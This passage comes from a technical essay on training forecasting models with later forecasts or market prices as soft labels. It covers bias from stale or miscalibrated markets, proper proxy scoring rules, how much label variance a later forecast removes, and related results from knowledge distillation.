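so the target is unbiased. Another forecaster might instead report the midpoint between the right answer and 0.5, giving 0.3 or 0.6. These average 0.4, which is biased. A calibration plot would show much the same fault in both, since events occur less often than the lower forecast implies and more often than the higher one implies. Timid forecasts are harmless as targets if they stay too close to m, but not if they stay too close to one half.

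### How real later forecasts fail

*Missing evidence* is probably the most common problem when a language model makes the later forecast. A model that searches the web in July may not find a report that was in the March prompt. The forgetful forecaster above shows the result, and more news doesn't make up for the lost evidence. Developers can avoid most of this problem by giving the later forecaster everything the early one saw.

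*Thin or skewed markets.* *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the median Kalshi market had only 47 trades. Thin trading is harmless when it only makes the price vary randomly around the right value, but a stale price is more serious. If the last trade took place before the early forecast, the price used as the later forecast is actually the older of the two, and the early forecaster may know things that the traders didn't.

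Prices can also be biased in predictable directions. Le measured the slope of an event's log-odds against the log-odds of its price. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 percent. For political markets on Kalshi, the slope was 1.83 between two days and a month before resolution. Going by the slope alone, a 70-cent price a week ahead corresponds to a probability of about 83 percent. The same distortion would turn the 0.1 and 0.7 of the running example into 0.23 and 0.61, which average 0.36 instead of 0.3. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes across types of market is estimation noise, but underconfidence in political markets appears on both exchanges.

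Kalshi's weather markets had slopes of 0.69 to 0.97 in the last two days, which means that prices were too extreme. The implications for training are less clear. Traders may have overreacted predictably, but purely random errors in the price would also lower the slope, as the coin-flipping forecaster shows, and would leave the target unbiased.

The measured direction of a market's bias can depend on how the data are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used 588 million Polymarket trades to test whether bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3 percent on average when every market counted equally, but gained 4.1 percent when related markets were grouped by event and each event counted equally. Weighted by money spent, they lost 19 percent, although the confidence interval includes zero. Training targets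 for unlikely outcomes could therefore be too high if a developer samples questions market by market, and too low if the developer samples event by event.

A single correction may not remove the bias in market prices, because the bias changes over time. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites Page and Clemen's finding that calibration varies with both the price and the time left to settlement. It also cites Charles Manski's result that a price doesn't uniquely identify traders' average belief when they differ in their beliefs or attitudes to risk.

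A changed reading of the question biases the target only when the later forecast q and the outcome y follow different readings. Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a product by June, and the later forecaster counts a release to a few selected customers but the person who resolves the question doesn't. Her forecasts will be too high on average. If the resolver instead announces in April that a limited release counts, the announcement changes y as well as q. It is then ordinary news, which the early forecaster should have allowed for.

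Looking at the forecasts alone may not expose this mistake. Wilkinson and Ferro say their test of a forecast sequence mainly checks its internal consistency. They imagine testing a well-calibrated sequence of forecasts for one quantity against the outcome of an unrelated quantity. Only the comparison between the last forecast and the outcome would change, so the sequence would probably still pass.

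A later forecaster who copies the early forecast gives q = p. The gradient is then zero, so training stops even if p is wrong. Partial copying is more likely. Wilkinson and Ferro describe a forecaster who knows the best current forecast but is reluctant to change her mind, so she reports the midpoint between it and her previous forecast. In the running example, if her previous forecast was 0.3, this is the harmless timidity described earlier. If it was 0.5, she reports 0.3 or 0.6, with an expected value of 0.4, and training on her forecasts removes only half of the error.

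### Scoring forecasters against a proxy

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, used the unbiasedness condition to score people before events resolve. Their examples include a question about whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030, and an intelligence agency that has to decide which analysts to hire before enough of their questions have closed. In place of the outcome they use a proxy, which is any number between 0 and 1 with a statistical link to the true probability. The quadratic version of their rule pays the forecaster

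1 − (report − proxy)²,

so higher is better.

Their Theorem 6 shows that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average, given the true probability, equals that probability. This is because expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the mean of the target. Individual proxy values need not equal the true probability. The resolved outcome is an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with the true probability and 0 otherwise, so the ordinary Brier score is a special case.

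Theorem 6 conditions on the true probability alone, because the forecaster it describes knows nothing else that would help to predict the proxy. A trained model may have other useful inputs, such as the question's topic. Suppose that on questions with a true probability of 0.3, the market that runs high on politics and low on sports has an average price of 0.4 for politics, 0.2 for sports and 0.3 overall. This satisfies the theorem, but a model trained on those prices with the topic as an input will still learn 0.4 for politics and 0.2 for sports. Witkowski and colleagues expect any real proxy to be slightly biased, and point out that a strategic forecaster would have to know the bias to exploit it. Gradient descent, however, will fit any bias that is predictable from the model's inputs, even if nobody knows the bias exists.

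#### The median variant

A more general theorem in the paper allows properties other than the mean. If the *median* of the proxy equals the true probability, a score that is strictly proper for the median, such as absolute error, gives a strictly proper proxy rule. This could be useful when a proxy is usually right but occasionally far off. For example, if a recording error changes a proxy from 0.3 to 1 one time in ten, its mean is 0.37 but its median is still 0.3.

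The median variant seldom suits later forecasts. In the running example, absolute error leads to a forecast of 0.1 instead of 0.3, even when the later forecaster makes no errors. News often moves probabilities unevenly, with a large chance of a small fall and a small chance of a large rise, and the averaging rule then keeps the mean correct but not the median. Hoga and Dimitriadis found a related problem with forecasts of a median, such as the median of next year's inflation. Noise in the measured figure can change which forecast appears better, and they prove that only a perfect measurement rules this out.

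#### The test on Good Judgment data

Witkowski and colleagues tested the quadratic rule on data from the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of geopolitical events for the US intelligence community. After cleaning the data, they had 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions from 2013–14. Each forecast was the average of one person's answers to a question during its first week.

For the proxy they used an "extremized mean" of everyone's forecasts on the question. If the plain mean is a, the proxy is

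a² / (a² + (1 − a)²),

which doubles the log-odds and turns 0.7 into 0.84. They explain the reason for this step with a coin that lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, with both equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and then forecast the next flip. Someone who saw heads should answer 0.68. If both saw heads, the right answer given both flips is 13/17, about 0.76, but the plain mean is still 0.68.

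In the same example, a plain mean would be a biased target. Someone who saw heads expects the other person to see heads with probability 0.68, which would make the pooled answer 0.76. Otherwise the evidence cancels and the pooled answer is 0.5. The average pooled answer is 0.68 × 0.76 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, which matches the forecaster's own probability. The average of the plain mean is 0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.62, so training on it would make each forecaster too cautious. The correct exponent in this example is about 1.56. Witkowski and colleagues used 2, which had worked best in earlier seasons of the tournament. The right value depends on how much of their evidence the forecasters share, and it would be 1 if they all saw the same flip.

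Witkowski and colleagues tested whether the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters. They used the 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and used the outcomes to pick a winner. They then drew between 1 and 30 of the pair's other questions, picked a winner once by outcomes and once by the proxy, and counted how often each method agreed with the original winner.

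The original winner is not always the better forecaster, since luck has a large effect on scores over 30 outcomes. To correct for this, Witkowski and colleagues compared two separate sets of 30 outcomes and found that the same forecaster won on both 71 percent of the time. If the better forecaster wins on each set with probability c, the same forecaster wins on both with probability c² + (1 − c)². Setting this to 0.71 gives c = 0.82. With 30 questions, the proxy picked the original winner 65 percent of the time. If it picks the better forecaster with probability p, then 0.82p + 0.18(1 − p) = 0.65, which gives p = 0.73. Both probabilities are probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats all pairs as equally easy to separate, and some were presumably close to tied.

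From five questions on, the proxy's agreement rate rose more slowly than that of outcomes, and it seemed to be levelling off below 0.82, the highest rate possible given the errors in the original winner. Witkowski and colleagues take this to suggest that the extremized mean is not perfectly unbiased. More questions average out noise but not bias. Under squared error, the forecast closer to the average proxy wins in the long run. If the true probability is 0.3 and two people answer 0.3 and 0.4, the forecast of 0.4 wins whenever the proxy averages more than 0.35, even over many such questions.

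With up to four questions, the proxy did slightly better than outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues suggest that this is because proxy scores vary less, which matters most when there are few questions. On a single question, the forecast closer to the outcome always gets the better score. In the earlier example, where the true probability is 0.3 and the forecasts are 0.3 and 0.2, the better forecast wins on a single outcome only 30 percent of the time. It wins against any proxy above 0.25, so a crowd estimate can be moderately wrong and still do better than the outcome.

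The proxy was also used to score the two forecasters on the same 30 questions that named the original winner, before any had resolved. It predicted that winner 71 percent of the time, and scoring the forecasters on 30 outcomes from other questions was equally accurate. This is the relevant comparison for someone who wants to give more weight to the better forecasters on questions that are still open.

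*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that proxy scores reflect accuracy as long as one can build an unbiased proxy from the forecasters' reports. Building the proxy from the reports also makes the scores vulnerable to collusion or copying. For example, if the proxy is the extremized mean and everyone answers 1, the proxy is also 1 and everyone gets a perfect score.

The extremized mean in this test was an aggregate from the same first week as the forecasts it was used to score, so it added other people's evidence rather than a month of news. A later forecast must meet the same unbiasedness condition, but the advantage with few questions may not hold for later forecasts. In the running example, the later forecast is either 0.1 or 0.7, and scoring against it would rank an early forecast of 0.3 above one of 0.2 only when it is 0.7, after good news that arrives one time in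 three.

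## How much label variance a later forecast removes

Given the early information, a resolved outcome and an unbiased later forecast have the same average, so they train a forecaster toward the same answer. They differ in label variance, which measures how far a single target tends to lie from that average. The outcome is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, so its label variance is m(1 − m). If the later forecaster makes no errors, then q = r, and the label variance of her forecast is Var(r), the variance of r given the early information.

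Low variance helps here because both targets are unbiased. It has no value by itself, since a target of 0.5 on every question has no variance.

### News and remaining chance

The average of r(1 − r) is the average of r minus the average of r². By the averaging rule, the average of r is m. By the definition of variance, the average of r² is Var(r) + m². Therefore E[r(1 − r)] = m − m² − Var(r), or

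m(1 − m) = Var(r) + E[r(1 − r)],

where every average is taken over what might happen given the early information. Statisticians call the general result the law of total variance.

Var(r) comes from news that arrives between the early date and the later one. E[r(1 − r)] is the average variance that remains in the outcome once that news is known. A model trained on outcomes has to average out both parts, but a model trained on r only has to average out the first.

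In the running example, r is 0.2 below m with probability 2/3 and 0.4 above it with probability 1/3, so Var(r) = (2/3) × 0.04 + (1/3) × 0.16 = 0.08. After bad news r(1 − r) is 0.09, and after good news it is 0.21, for an average of 0.13. Var(r) and this average add up to the full label variance, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Training on the later forecast removes the 0.13, which is 62 percent of the total.

The 0.13 of label variance removed is also the later forecaster's expected Brier score against outcomes. The two are equal for any forecaster who reports r, so the more informative her news is, the less label variance she removes. A forecaster with a Brier score of zero would be reporting the outcome itself and would remove none.

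A developer can estimate both parts of the variance before any question resolves. The average of q(1 − q) estimates the part due to remaining chance, and the average of (q − p)² estimates the part due to news. The second estimate is too high if the early forecasts p differ from m, because it then also includes the average of (p − m)².

### What one soft label is worth

Suppose a developer has 100 questions like the one in the example, each with its own separate news. The average of the 100 later forecasts estimates m with a standard error of √(0.08/100), or 0.028. The average of 100 outcomes has a standard error of 0.046, and reducing it to 0.028 would take about 262 outcomes. For estimating m, one later forecast is therefore as useful as m(1 − m)/Var(r) = 0.21/0.08, or about 2.6, outcomes.

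The number of questions needed to compare forecasters falls by the same factor. Telling a forecast of 0.3 from one of 0.2 takes roughly 340 questions with outcomes and about 130 with later forecasts. The difference between their squared errors is 0.2y − 0.05, where y is the target, so its variance shrinks in proportion to the label variance.

The gain depends heavily on how decisive the news is.

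| Later forecast | Outcome variance | Due to news | Remaining chance | Share removed | Outcomes per soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.210 | 0.010 | 0.200 | 95% | 21 |
| 0.1 (2/3) or 0.7 (1/3) | 0.210 | 0.080 | 0.130 | 62% | 2.6 |
| 0.01 (9/10) or 0.9 (1/10) | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 20% | 1.25 |

In the last row the news nearly settles the question, so the later forecast is almost as noisy as the outcome.

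These factors can't be averaged across a mixed training set, because the noisiest questions contribute most of each combined variance. If half the questions are like the first row and half like the last, the outcomes have a combined variance of 0.299 and the soft labels 0.081. A soft label is then worth only 3.7 outcomes for estimating the overall average probability, whereas the mean of 21 and 1.25 is about 11.

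### What happens to the gradient

Under any strictly proper score, the gradient with respect to each parameter is p − q times a factor that doesn't depend on the target. Because p is fixed for a given question and model, the gradient variance due to the label falls by the same 62 percent for every parameter, whether or not p is close to m. The standard deviation of the label noise falls by 38 percent.

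Training on a later forecast doesn't reduce other sources of noise, such as variation between questions. Suppose an untrained model answers 0.5 to everything, and half the questions are like the example while the other half mirror it, with a true probability of 0.7. Under the log score, the expected slope per unit of log-odds is 0.2 on the first kind and −0.2 on the second, which adds 0.04 to the variance of the slope on a randomly chosen question. Replacing outcomes with later forecasts then cuts the total variance from 0.25 to 0.12, a reduction of 52 percent instead of 62. The extra variance disappears as the model learns to give each question its own probability, so label noise matters most late in training. Better targets also can't make up for a narrow choice of questions, since a model learns little about shipping from a thousand soft labels about elections.

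Shocks shared by many questions can remove almost the whole benefit. Suppose a single election result moves the probabilities of all 100 questions to 0.1 or all of them to 0.7, and the outcomes are independent given that result. The average of the 100 outcomes then has variance 0.08 + 0.13/100 = 0.0813. The 100 later forecasts are identical, so they contain no more information about m than one of them does, and their average has variance 0.08, which is less than 2 percent lower. The reduction is small because averaging the outcomes already removes most of the remaining chance, and averaging doesn't remove the shared news under either target.

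If the shared shock comes after the later date, the benefit is much larger than usual. Suppose 100 questions each have a forecast of 0.3 until one court ruling resolves them all the same way. The average outcome is then 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.21 regardless of the number of questions. Forecasts made the day before the ruling are all 0.3, so they have no variance.

A language model that reasons before it answers adds another kind of noise. Its reasoning is partly random, so it might answer 0.2 on one attempt and 0.4 on the next. If a developer trains it by sampling several answers and rewarding the better ones, each update depends on which answers were sampled. Scoring against a later forecast instead of the outcome makes the comparison between 0.2 and 0.4 less noisy, reducing the standard deviation of the difference between their squared errors from 0.18 to 0.11. But it doesn't affect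 which answers the model samples, and only more attempts per question reduce that noise.

When a reasoning model also supplies the target, its own randomness adds to the label variance. If its answers scatter around r with a standard deviation of 0.1, the label variance rises from 0.08 to 0.09, and a soft label is worth 2.3 outcomes instead of 2.6. Averaging four independent answers brings this back up to 2.5. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves for linear regression that averaging k responses per input reduces this noise in proportion to 1/k. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the responses share, such as those of a model that learned from the same data.

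### Choosing the target date

The split holds for any later date, and changing the date shifts variance from one part to the other. In the example, suppose a hint after two weeks moves the probability to 0.2 or 0.5, the month's news then moves it to 0.1 or 0.7 as before, and it stands at 0.02 or 0.98 on the last day before resolution.

| Date of the target | Possible values | Due to news | Remaining chance | Outcomes per target |
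|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early date | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | unlimited |
| Two weeks later | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 10.5 |
| One month later | 0.1 or 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| Last day | 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Resolution | 0 or 1 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove a general version of this pattern. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement in beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In the table, the average squared revision is 0.02 in the first two weeks and 0.06 in the next two. These add up to 0.08, the amount by which the remaining chance has fallen. A developer with a record of daily market prices can therefore add up the average squared price changes to see how label variance grows as the target date moves later. Augenblick and Rabin also use the equality to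 test whether beliefs are rational. If prices move more than uncertainty falls, some of the movement is probably noise.

The earliest target has the least label variance, but the first row of the table assumes a forecaster who already knows m, and anyone with such a forecaster doesn't need to train another. An ordinary forecaster asked on the early date can offer only an opinion based on the same evidence, and that opinion may be mistaken. News gradually corrects such mistakes. Suppose the later forecaster wrongly starts from 0.5 but weighs all the subsequent evidence correctly. On the early date her forecast is 0.2 too high. After the month's news she reports about 0.21 or 0.84, with an average of 0.42, and on the last day she is too high by only about 0.02 on average. A later date therefore gives a target that depends less on her initial judgment but has more label variance.

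Elapsed time is often a poor guide to how much news has arrived. In the SpaceX question that Lee and colleagues analysed, most of the news comes from a single test in February, which succeeds with probability π and moves the probability of the flight to β or α depending on the result. The test contributes a variance of π(1 − π)(β − α)², all on the day it takes place. Moving the target date from the day before the test to the day after would therefore change the label variance far more than waiting a month at another time. The same applies to elections and court rulings, and a target date before one of these events also avoids a shock that many questions share.

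Several later forecasts for the same question are not independent labels. The one-month forecast in the table equals the two-week forecast plus the effect of further news, so averaging the two gives a label variance of 0.035, higher than the two-week forecast's 0.02. Averaging can still help if the forecasts contain independent random errors, such as price noise in a thinly traded market, because it reduces those errors.

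### The same argument in distillation

The variance argument comes from research on distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's probabilities instead of the labels. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) sought to explain why this often works better. They considered an ideal teacher that reports the true probability of each class given the input. They proved that, for any fixed student, replacing the labels with these probabilities does not change the expected value of the average loss on a random training sample and does not increase its variance. The variance stays the same only if, for every input, the student's loss is the same whichever of the possible labels occurs.

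*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance, which also gives the split above. But Menon and colleagues' teacher has the same input as the student, so its target is m and all the label variance disappears, whereas a later forecaster's target is r and the variance due to news remains. Their result also concerns the variance of the loss, which can understate the benefit. At p = 0.5 the loss is the same whether or not the event happens, so soft labels can't reduce its variance, but they do reduce the noise in the gradient, which points in opposite directions for the two outcomes.

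Menon and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data whose true probabilities they could calculate. They trained a logistic regression on between 5 and 500 examples, with 100 trials at each size, using either labels or true probabilities as targets. Training on the probabilities gave clearly better accuracy with few examples, and the gap narrowed as the number grew. We would expect this pattern if soft labels act like extra data, which help most when data are scarce.

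With real teachers, they found that accuracy was a poor guide to choosing one. They trained image classifiers of increasing depth on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used each to teach a student with 8 layers. Deeper teachers classified more images correctly, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* objects that the variance argument doesn't explain why the student's accuracy should improve. The objection has less force in forecasting, where the probability itself is the goal. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation*, assumed lower variance based on earlier experiments rather than deriving it.

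Two other lines of work are closer to forecasting, because their targets still vary given the student's input. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies labels from people who compare two answers from a language model. Annotators either have to pick the better answer or can also choose "same", coded as 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, 80 percent of people prefer the first answer. An unbiased three-level label could then be 0.5 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. Its variance is 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a yes-or-no label, so one three-level label is worth about 2.7 yes-or-no labels.

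Liu and colleagues call one label a "hierarchical expectation" of another if, whenever the first takes a given value, the second averages to that value. The later forecast r is related to the outcome y in this way. They prove that when the loss is linear in the label, using such a label lowers the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer-grained feedback were more accurate, including on kinds of data not in the training set.

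Karlsson, Willbo and colleagues (2021), in *Using Time-Series Privileged Information for Provably Efficient Learning of Prediction Models*, study the setting closest in timing to training on later forecasts. Their model must predict an outcome from measurements taken at the start, but during training it can also learn from measurements taken between the start and the outcome. Like next month's news, these later measurements are unavailable when the prediction is made. For linear systems with normally distributed noise, they prove that an algorithm using the later measurements learns more efficiently than one that ignores them. On three real datasets, their method was generally better than ordinary training, particularly when data were scarce. The targets are measurements rather than probabilities, so the results support using intermediate information but don't test forecasts as labels. *Efficient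 learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information* (2022) studies the same problem for nonlinear models.

#### Noise in the steps of training

Menon and colleagues' argument is about the loss that the student minimises, whereas *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) examines the steps training takes towards the minimum. With a fixed learning rate (the size of each step), gradient descent on small batches gets near the best parameters and then keeps moving around them, because each batch's gradient is noisy.

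Safaryan and colleagues showed that distillation removes only part of this noise. They studied a teacher with the same architecture as the student and found that, for linear models, each distillation gradient equals the student's ordinary gradient minus λ times the teacher's gradient on the same example. Both gradients contain much of the same noise, so the subtraction cancels some of it. But the teacher's gradient also has a systematic part if the teacher isn't optimal, and subtracting that pushes the student in a wrong direction. With the best choice of λ, the noise term in their bound on the student's final error shrinks to a fraction

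1 − ρ²(1 − β) / (1 + β/γ)

of its original size. Here ρ is the correlation between the teacher's gradients and those of the best model, β is the systematic share of the teacher's squared gradient, and γ is the learning rate. With ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, distillation removes about two-thirds of the term at a learning rate of 0.05, but only 7 percent at 0.001. At the lower rate there is little noise left to remove, and the teacher's systematic error matters more.

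Adding back λ times the teacher's average gradient over the whole training set can remove the systematic error. In theory this allows full variance reduction, and in a test with a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images it lowered the training loss further than ordinary distillation did.

Safaryan and colleagues' result is also a partial reduction, but for different reasons than the 62 percent in the running example. In their setting, the labels are fixed and the noise comes from the random choice of training examples. Some of that noise stays because the teacher is imperfect. Label variance comes from chance in the events, and some of it stays even with a perfect later forecaster, because she reports news that the early forecaster couldn't have known. Their experiments also measure loss on the training labels, which a model can lower by fitting chance results.

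Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, study how chance in the labels affects training, assuming that the student is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. If the targets are those probabilities, the gradient at the best parameters is zero on every example, so training converges to them. With ordinary labels, or with probabilities that contain random errors, training gets only within a distance of them that depends on the learning rate and the noise. In a simulation, all the students approached the minimum at the same speed, but those with noisier targets stayed further from it and fluctuated more.

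Even a perfect later forecast belongs to the noisy case, because the news acts as a random error around m. For a yes-or-no event, where the two class probabilities must sum to 1, Morad and colleagues' formulas for the two kinds of gradient noise reduce to the ratio Var(q)/(m(1 − m)). In the example the ratio is 0.38, so 38 percent of the noise remains when the student has reached the right answer. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training reduces the effect of the remaining noise.

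Averaging several randomised predictions tends to give a teacher better probabilities. On CIFAR-100, teachers trained this way from scratch produced more accurate students than conventional teachers did in all 12 pairings of teacher and student. Conventional teachers converted to this form after training did so in 11 of the 12. The largest gain in student accuracy was from 69.4 to 73.6 percent, with a teacher trained from scratch that was only 0.3 points more accurate than the conventional one. Nobody knows the true class probabilities for photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of lower variance from that of less bias.

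#### The teacher as a prior

A review from 2026, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* by Fang, Lu and colleagues, accepts the variance argument but regards it as incomplete, because it doesn't explain how a student should combine the teacher's information with the labels. In their account, the teacher's probability acts as a prior belief about the student's answer. For a yes-or-no event, the prior is proportional to

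p^(λq) · (1 − p)^(λ(1 − q)).

The usual distillation loss is the cross-entropy against the actual outcome y plus λ times the divergence from the teacher's forecast q. The second term has the same form as the negative log-likelihood of λ extra observations, of which a share q were events. The weight λ, which developers normally set by trial and error, can therefore be read as a number of imaginary outcomes. Fang and colleagues argue that λ should vary from one input to another, since a teacher can be more reliable on some inputs than on others.

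It is tempting to set λ to 2.6 in the running example, but that would count the same evidence twice. The outcome and the later forecast for one question are not independent: y equals r plus the chance that remained after the later date. Their blended target, (y + λr)/(1 + λ), has a label variance of

0.08 + 0.13/(1 + λ)².

The label variance is 0.113 for λ = 1 and 0.090 for λ = 2.6, and it approaches 0.08 only as the weight on the outcome goes to zero. When q = r, the outcome adds only noise, so including it in the target helps only if the later forecast can be wrong.

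## How errors in the later forecast reach the earlier one

Training leads the early forecaster to q̄, the average later forecast, while the right answer, m, is the average of r. The error at the optimum is therefore

p − m = E[q − r | early information].

Training shifts the early forecast by the later forecaster's average error. If a market is 0.05 too high whatever the news, the targets in the running example are 0.15 and 0.75, and the model learns 0.35 instead of 0.30. If the market is 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low at random, with equal probability, the model still learns 0.30, and the errors only add a little variance to the labels.

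The later forecast's errors have to average zero when measured in probability, not in log-odds. Suppose a language model's forecasts are equally likely to be one unit of log-odds above or below the correct probability. After bad news its forecast is 0.04 or 0.23, which average 0.136 instead of 0.1. After good news its forecast is 0.46 or 0.86, which average 0.663 instead of 0.7. This kind of noise moves each average toward one half. Here the two shifts mostly cancel, and the early forecaster learns to forecast 0.311.

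### Overconfident later forecasts

Overconfidence isn't a constant bias, because it lowers forecasts that are below one half and raises those above it. Take a later forecaster who reads the news correctly but doubles the log-odds of the right answer, so that she reports

q = r² / (r² + (1 − r)²).

After bad news she reports 0.012 instead of 0.1, an error of −0.088. After good news she reports 0.845 instead of 0.7, an error of +0.145. Bad news is twice as common, so the average error is

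(2/3) × (−0.088) + (1/3) × 0.145 = −0.010,

and the early forecaster learns 0.290. The later forecasts are badly overconfident, yet almost none of this reaches the early one.

The result is very different when little happens between the two dates. Suppose r is 0.25 or 0.35, equally likely. The same forecaster reports 0.100 or 0.225. Both reports are too low, so the errors don't cancel, and the early forecaster learns their average, 0.162. This is close to 0.155, the result of doubling the log-odds of 0.3.

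With a short gap between the forecasts, the earlier one therefore inherits almost all of the later one's overconfidence, while a long gap with news in both directions can cancel much of it. But this cancellation requires the news to move some of the forecasts past one half. For example, an event might have probability 0.05, which the news moves to 0.02 (with probability 0.8) or 0.17 (with probability 0.2). Both values are below one half, so doubling the log-odds lowers both, and 0.17 becomes 0.040. The early forecaster learns 0.008, about a sixth of the correct 0.05. Many questions about unusual events are probably like this.

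Upward errors in the later forecast can also more than cancel the downward ones, in which case overconfidence makes the early forecast too cautious. Suppose bad news, which has probability 4/7, rules the event out, and good news raises its probability to 0.7. The true early probability is still 0.3. The overconfident forecaster correctly reports 0 after bad news but reports 0.845 after good news, so the early forecaster learns 0.362, which is too close to 0.5.

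### Underconfident later forecasts

Halving the log-odds models an underconfident forecaster in the same way. She reports 0.25 after bad news and 0.604 after good news, and the early forecaster learns 0.368. This error, 0.068, is far larger than the 0.010 from doubling. At r = 0.1, an overconfident forecaster can report at most 0.1 too low, while an underconfident one has much more room to err upward. With the small news, halving gives an early forecast of 0.395, almost the same as halving the log-odds of 0.3 directly.

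The next table applies both distortions to the sequence of dates used earlier for label variance. The right early forecast is 0.300 throughout.

| Date of the target | True later probability | Learned forecast, log-odds doubled | Label variance | Learned forecast, log-odds halved | Label variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early date | 0.3 | 0.155 | 0 | 0.396 | 0 |
| Two weeks later | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.389 | 0.006 |
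| One month later | 0.1 or 0.7 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 0.368 | 0.028 |
| Last day | 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.344 | 0.116 |

Overconfidence also increases the variance of the targets. After one month the variance is 0.154, compared with 0.08 for a forecaster who makes no errors and 0.21 for resolved outcomes. This undoes 57 percent of the reduction in variance, so a soft label is as informative as about 1.4 outcomes instead of 2.6. A long gap protects the early forecast from bias, but an overconfident forecaster's labels are then not much better than outcomes.

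Underconfidence reduces the variance to 0.028, well below that of the correct forecasts. A developer who chose the least noisy targets would pick the underconfident ones, even though training on them produces a worse forecast.

### What the bias costs

If the early forecaster ends up at p instead of m, her expected Brier score against outcomes is worse by (p − m)². Her expected log score is worse by KL(m‖p), which for small errors is approximately

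(p − m)² / (2m(1 − m)).

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two divergences to measure how far a forecast is from a market price. Its Brier version sums over both outcomes, so it is twice as large.

| Error in the later forecast | Right forecast | Learned forecast | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too high | 0.30 | 0.350 | 0.0025 | 0.0056 |
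| Log-odds doubled, large news | 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Log-odds doubled, small news | 0.30 | 0.162 | 0.0189 | 0.0585 |
| Log-odds halved, large news | 0.30 | 0.368 | 0.0046 | 0.0103 |
| Log-odds halved, small news | 0.30 | 0.395 | 0.0090 | 0.0194 |
| Log-odds doubled, event stays unlikely | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.0017 | 0.0486 |

The last row shows how much the choice of score matters for rare events. The forecast is six times too low, which barely affects the Brier score, but the log loss is nearly as large as in the worst case above. The approximation is poor here, giving 0.018 instead of 0.049, because the error is almost as large as the probability itself.

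Whether a bias is tolerable depends on the number of questions. Suppose a developer estimates m by averaging n targets that run 0.05 too high and have a variance of 0.08. The expected squared error is 0.0025 + 0.08/n, compared with 0.21/n for outcomes, so later forecasts are better only with fewer than 52 questions. With the large news, the break-even point is about 530 questions for doubled log-odds and 39 for halved log-odds. Fang and colleagues describe the same trade-off between bias and variance for distillation.

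### Errors in market prices

Most studies of real forecasters report a calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and event frequencies, ignoring sign. This can mislead when choosing training targets. In the running example, the forecaster who doubles her log-odds has a calibration error of 0.107 but passes on only 0.010 to the earlier forecast. The market that runs 0.05 too high has a smaller calibration error, 0.05, but passes on all of it. Judging a training target requires the signed errors, preferably broken down by topic and time to resolution.

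For prediction markets, the calibration slopes Le estimated from 429,000 contracts come closest to providing them. If prices have no overall tilt toward yes or no, a slope of b means that the price's log-odds are about 1/b times the correct log-odds. The next table gives some of the Kalshi slopes and the early forecast that would result in the running example if prices were distorted by the amount in the middle column.

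| Topic | Slope, 1–2 days before resolution | Slope, 1 week to 1 month | Slope, over 1 month | Learned forecast (right answer 0.300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 0.359 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 0.332 |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 0.318 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 0.315 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.308 |
| Crypto | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.307 |

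Prices more than a week before resolution are mostly too close to 50 percent, which corresponds to a calibration slope above 1. Averaged over topics and trade sizes, the slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. Random pricing errors can't easily explain this, since they tend to lower the slope. The compression is a problem for targets taken long before resolution, because little news may have arrived by then, and training would pass almost all of the compression on to the earlier forecast.

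Politics is the outlier, with a calibration error of 0.117, compared with 0.007 to 0.022 for the other five topics. A curve fitted without assuming the log-odds form gives similar results. At a price of 75 cents, events happened about 89 percent of the time in politics and 69 percent in weather. The slopes are less certain than they would be if trades were independent, because many trades concern the same event. Accounting for this makes their standard errors roughly 50 times as large.

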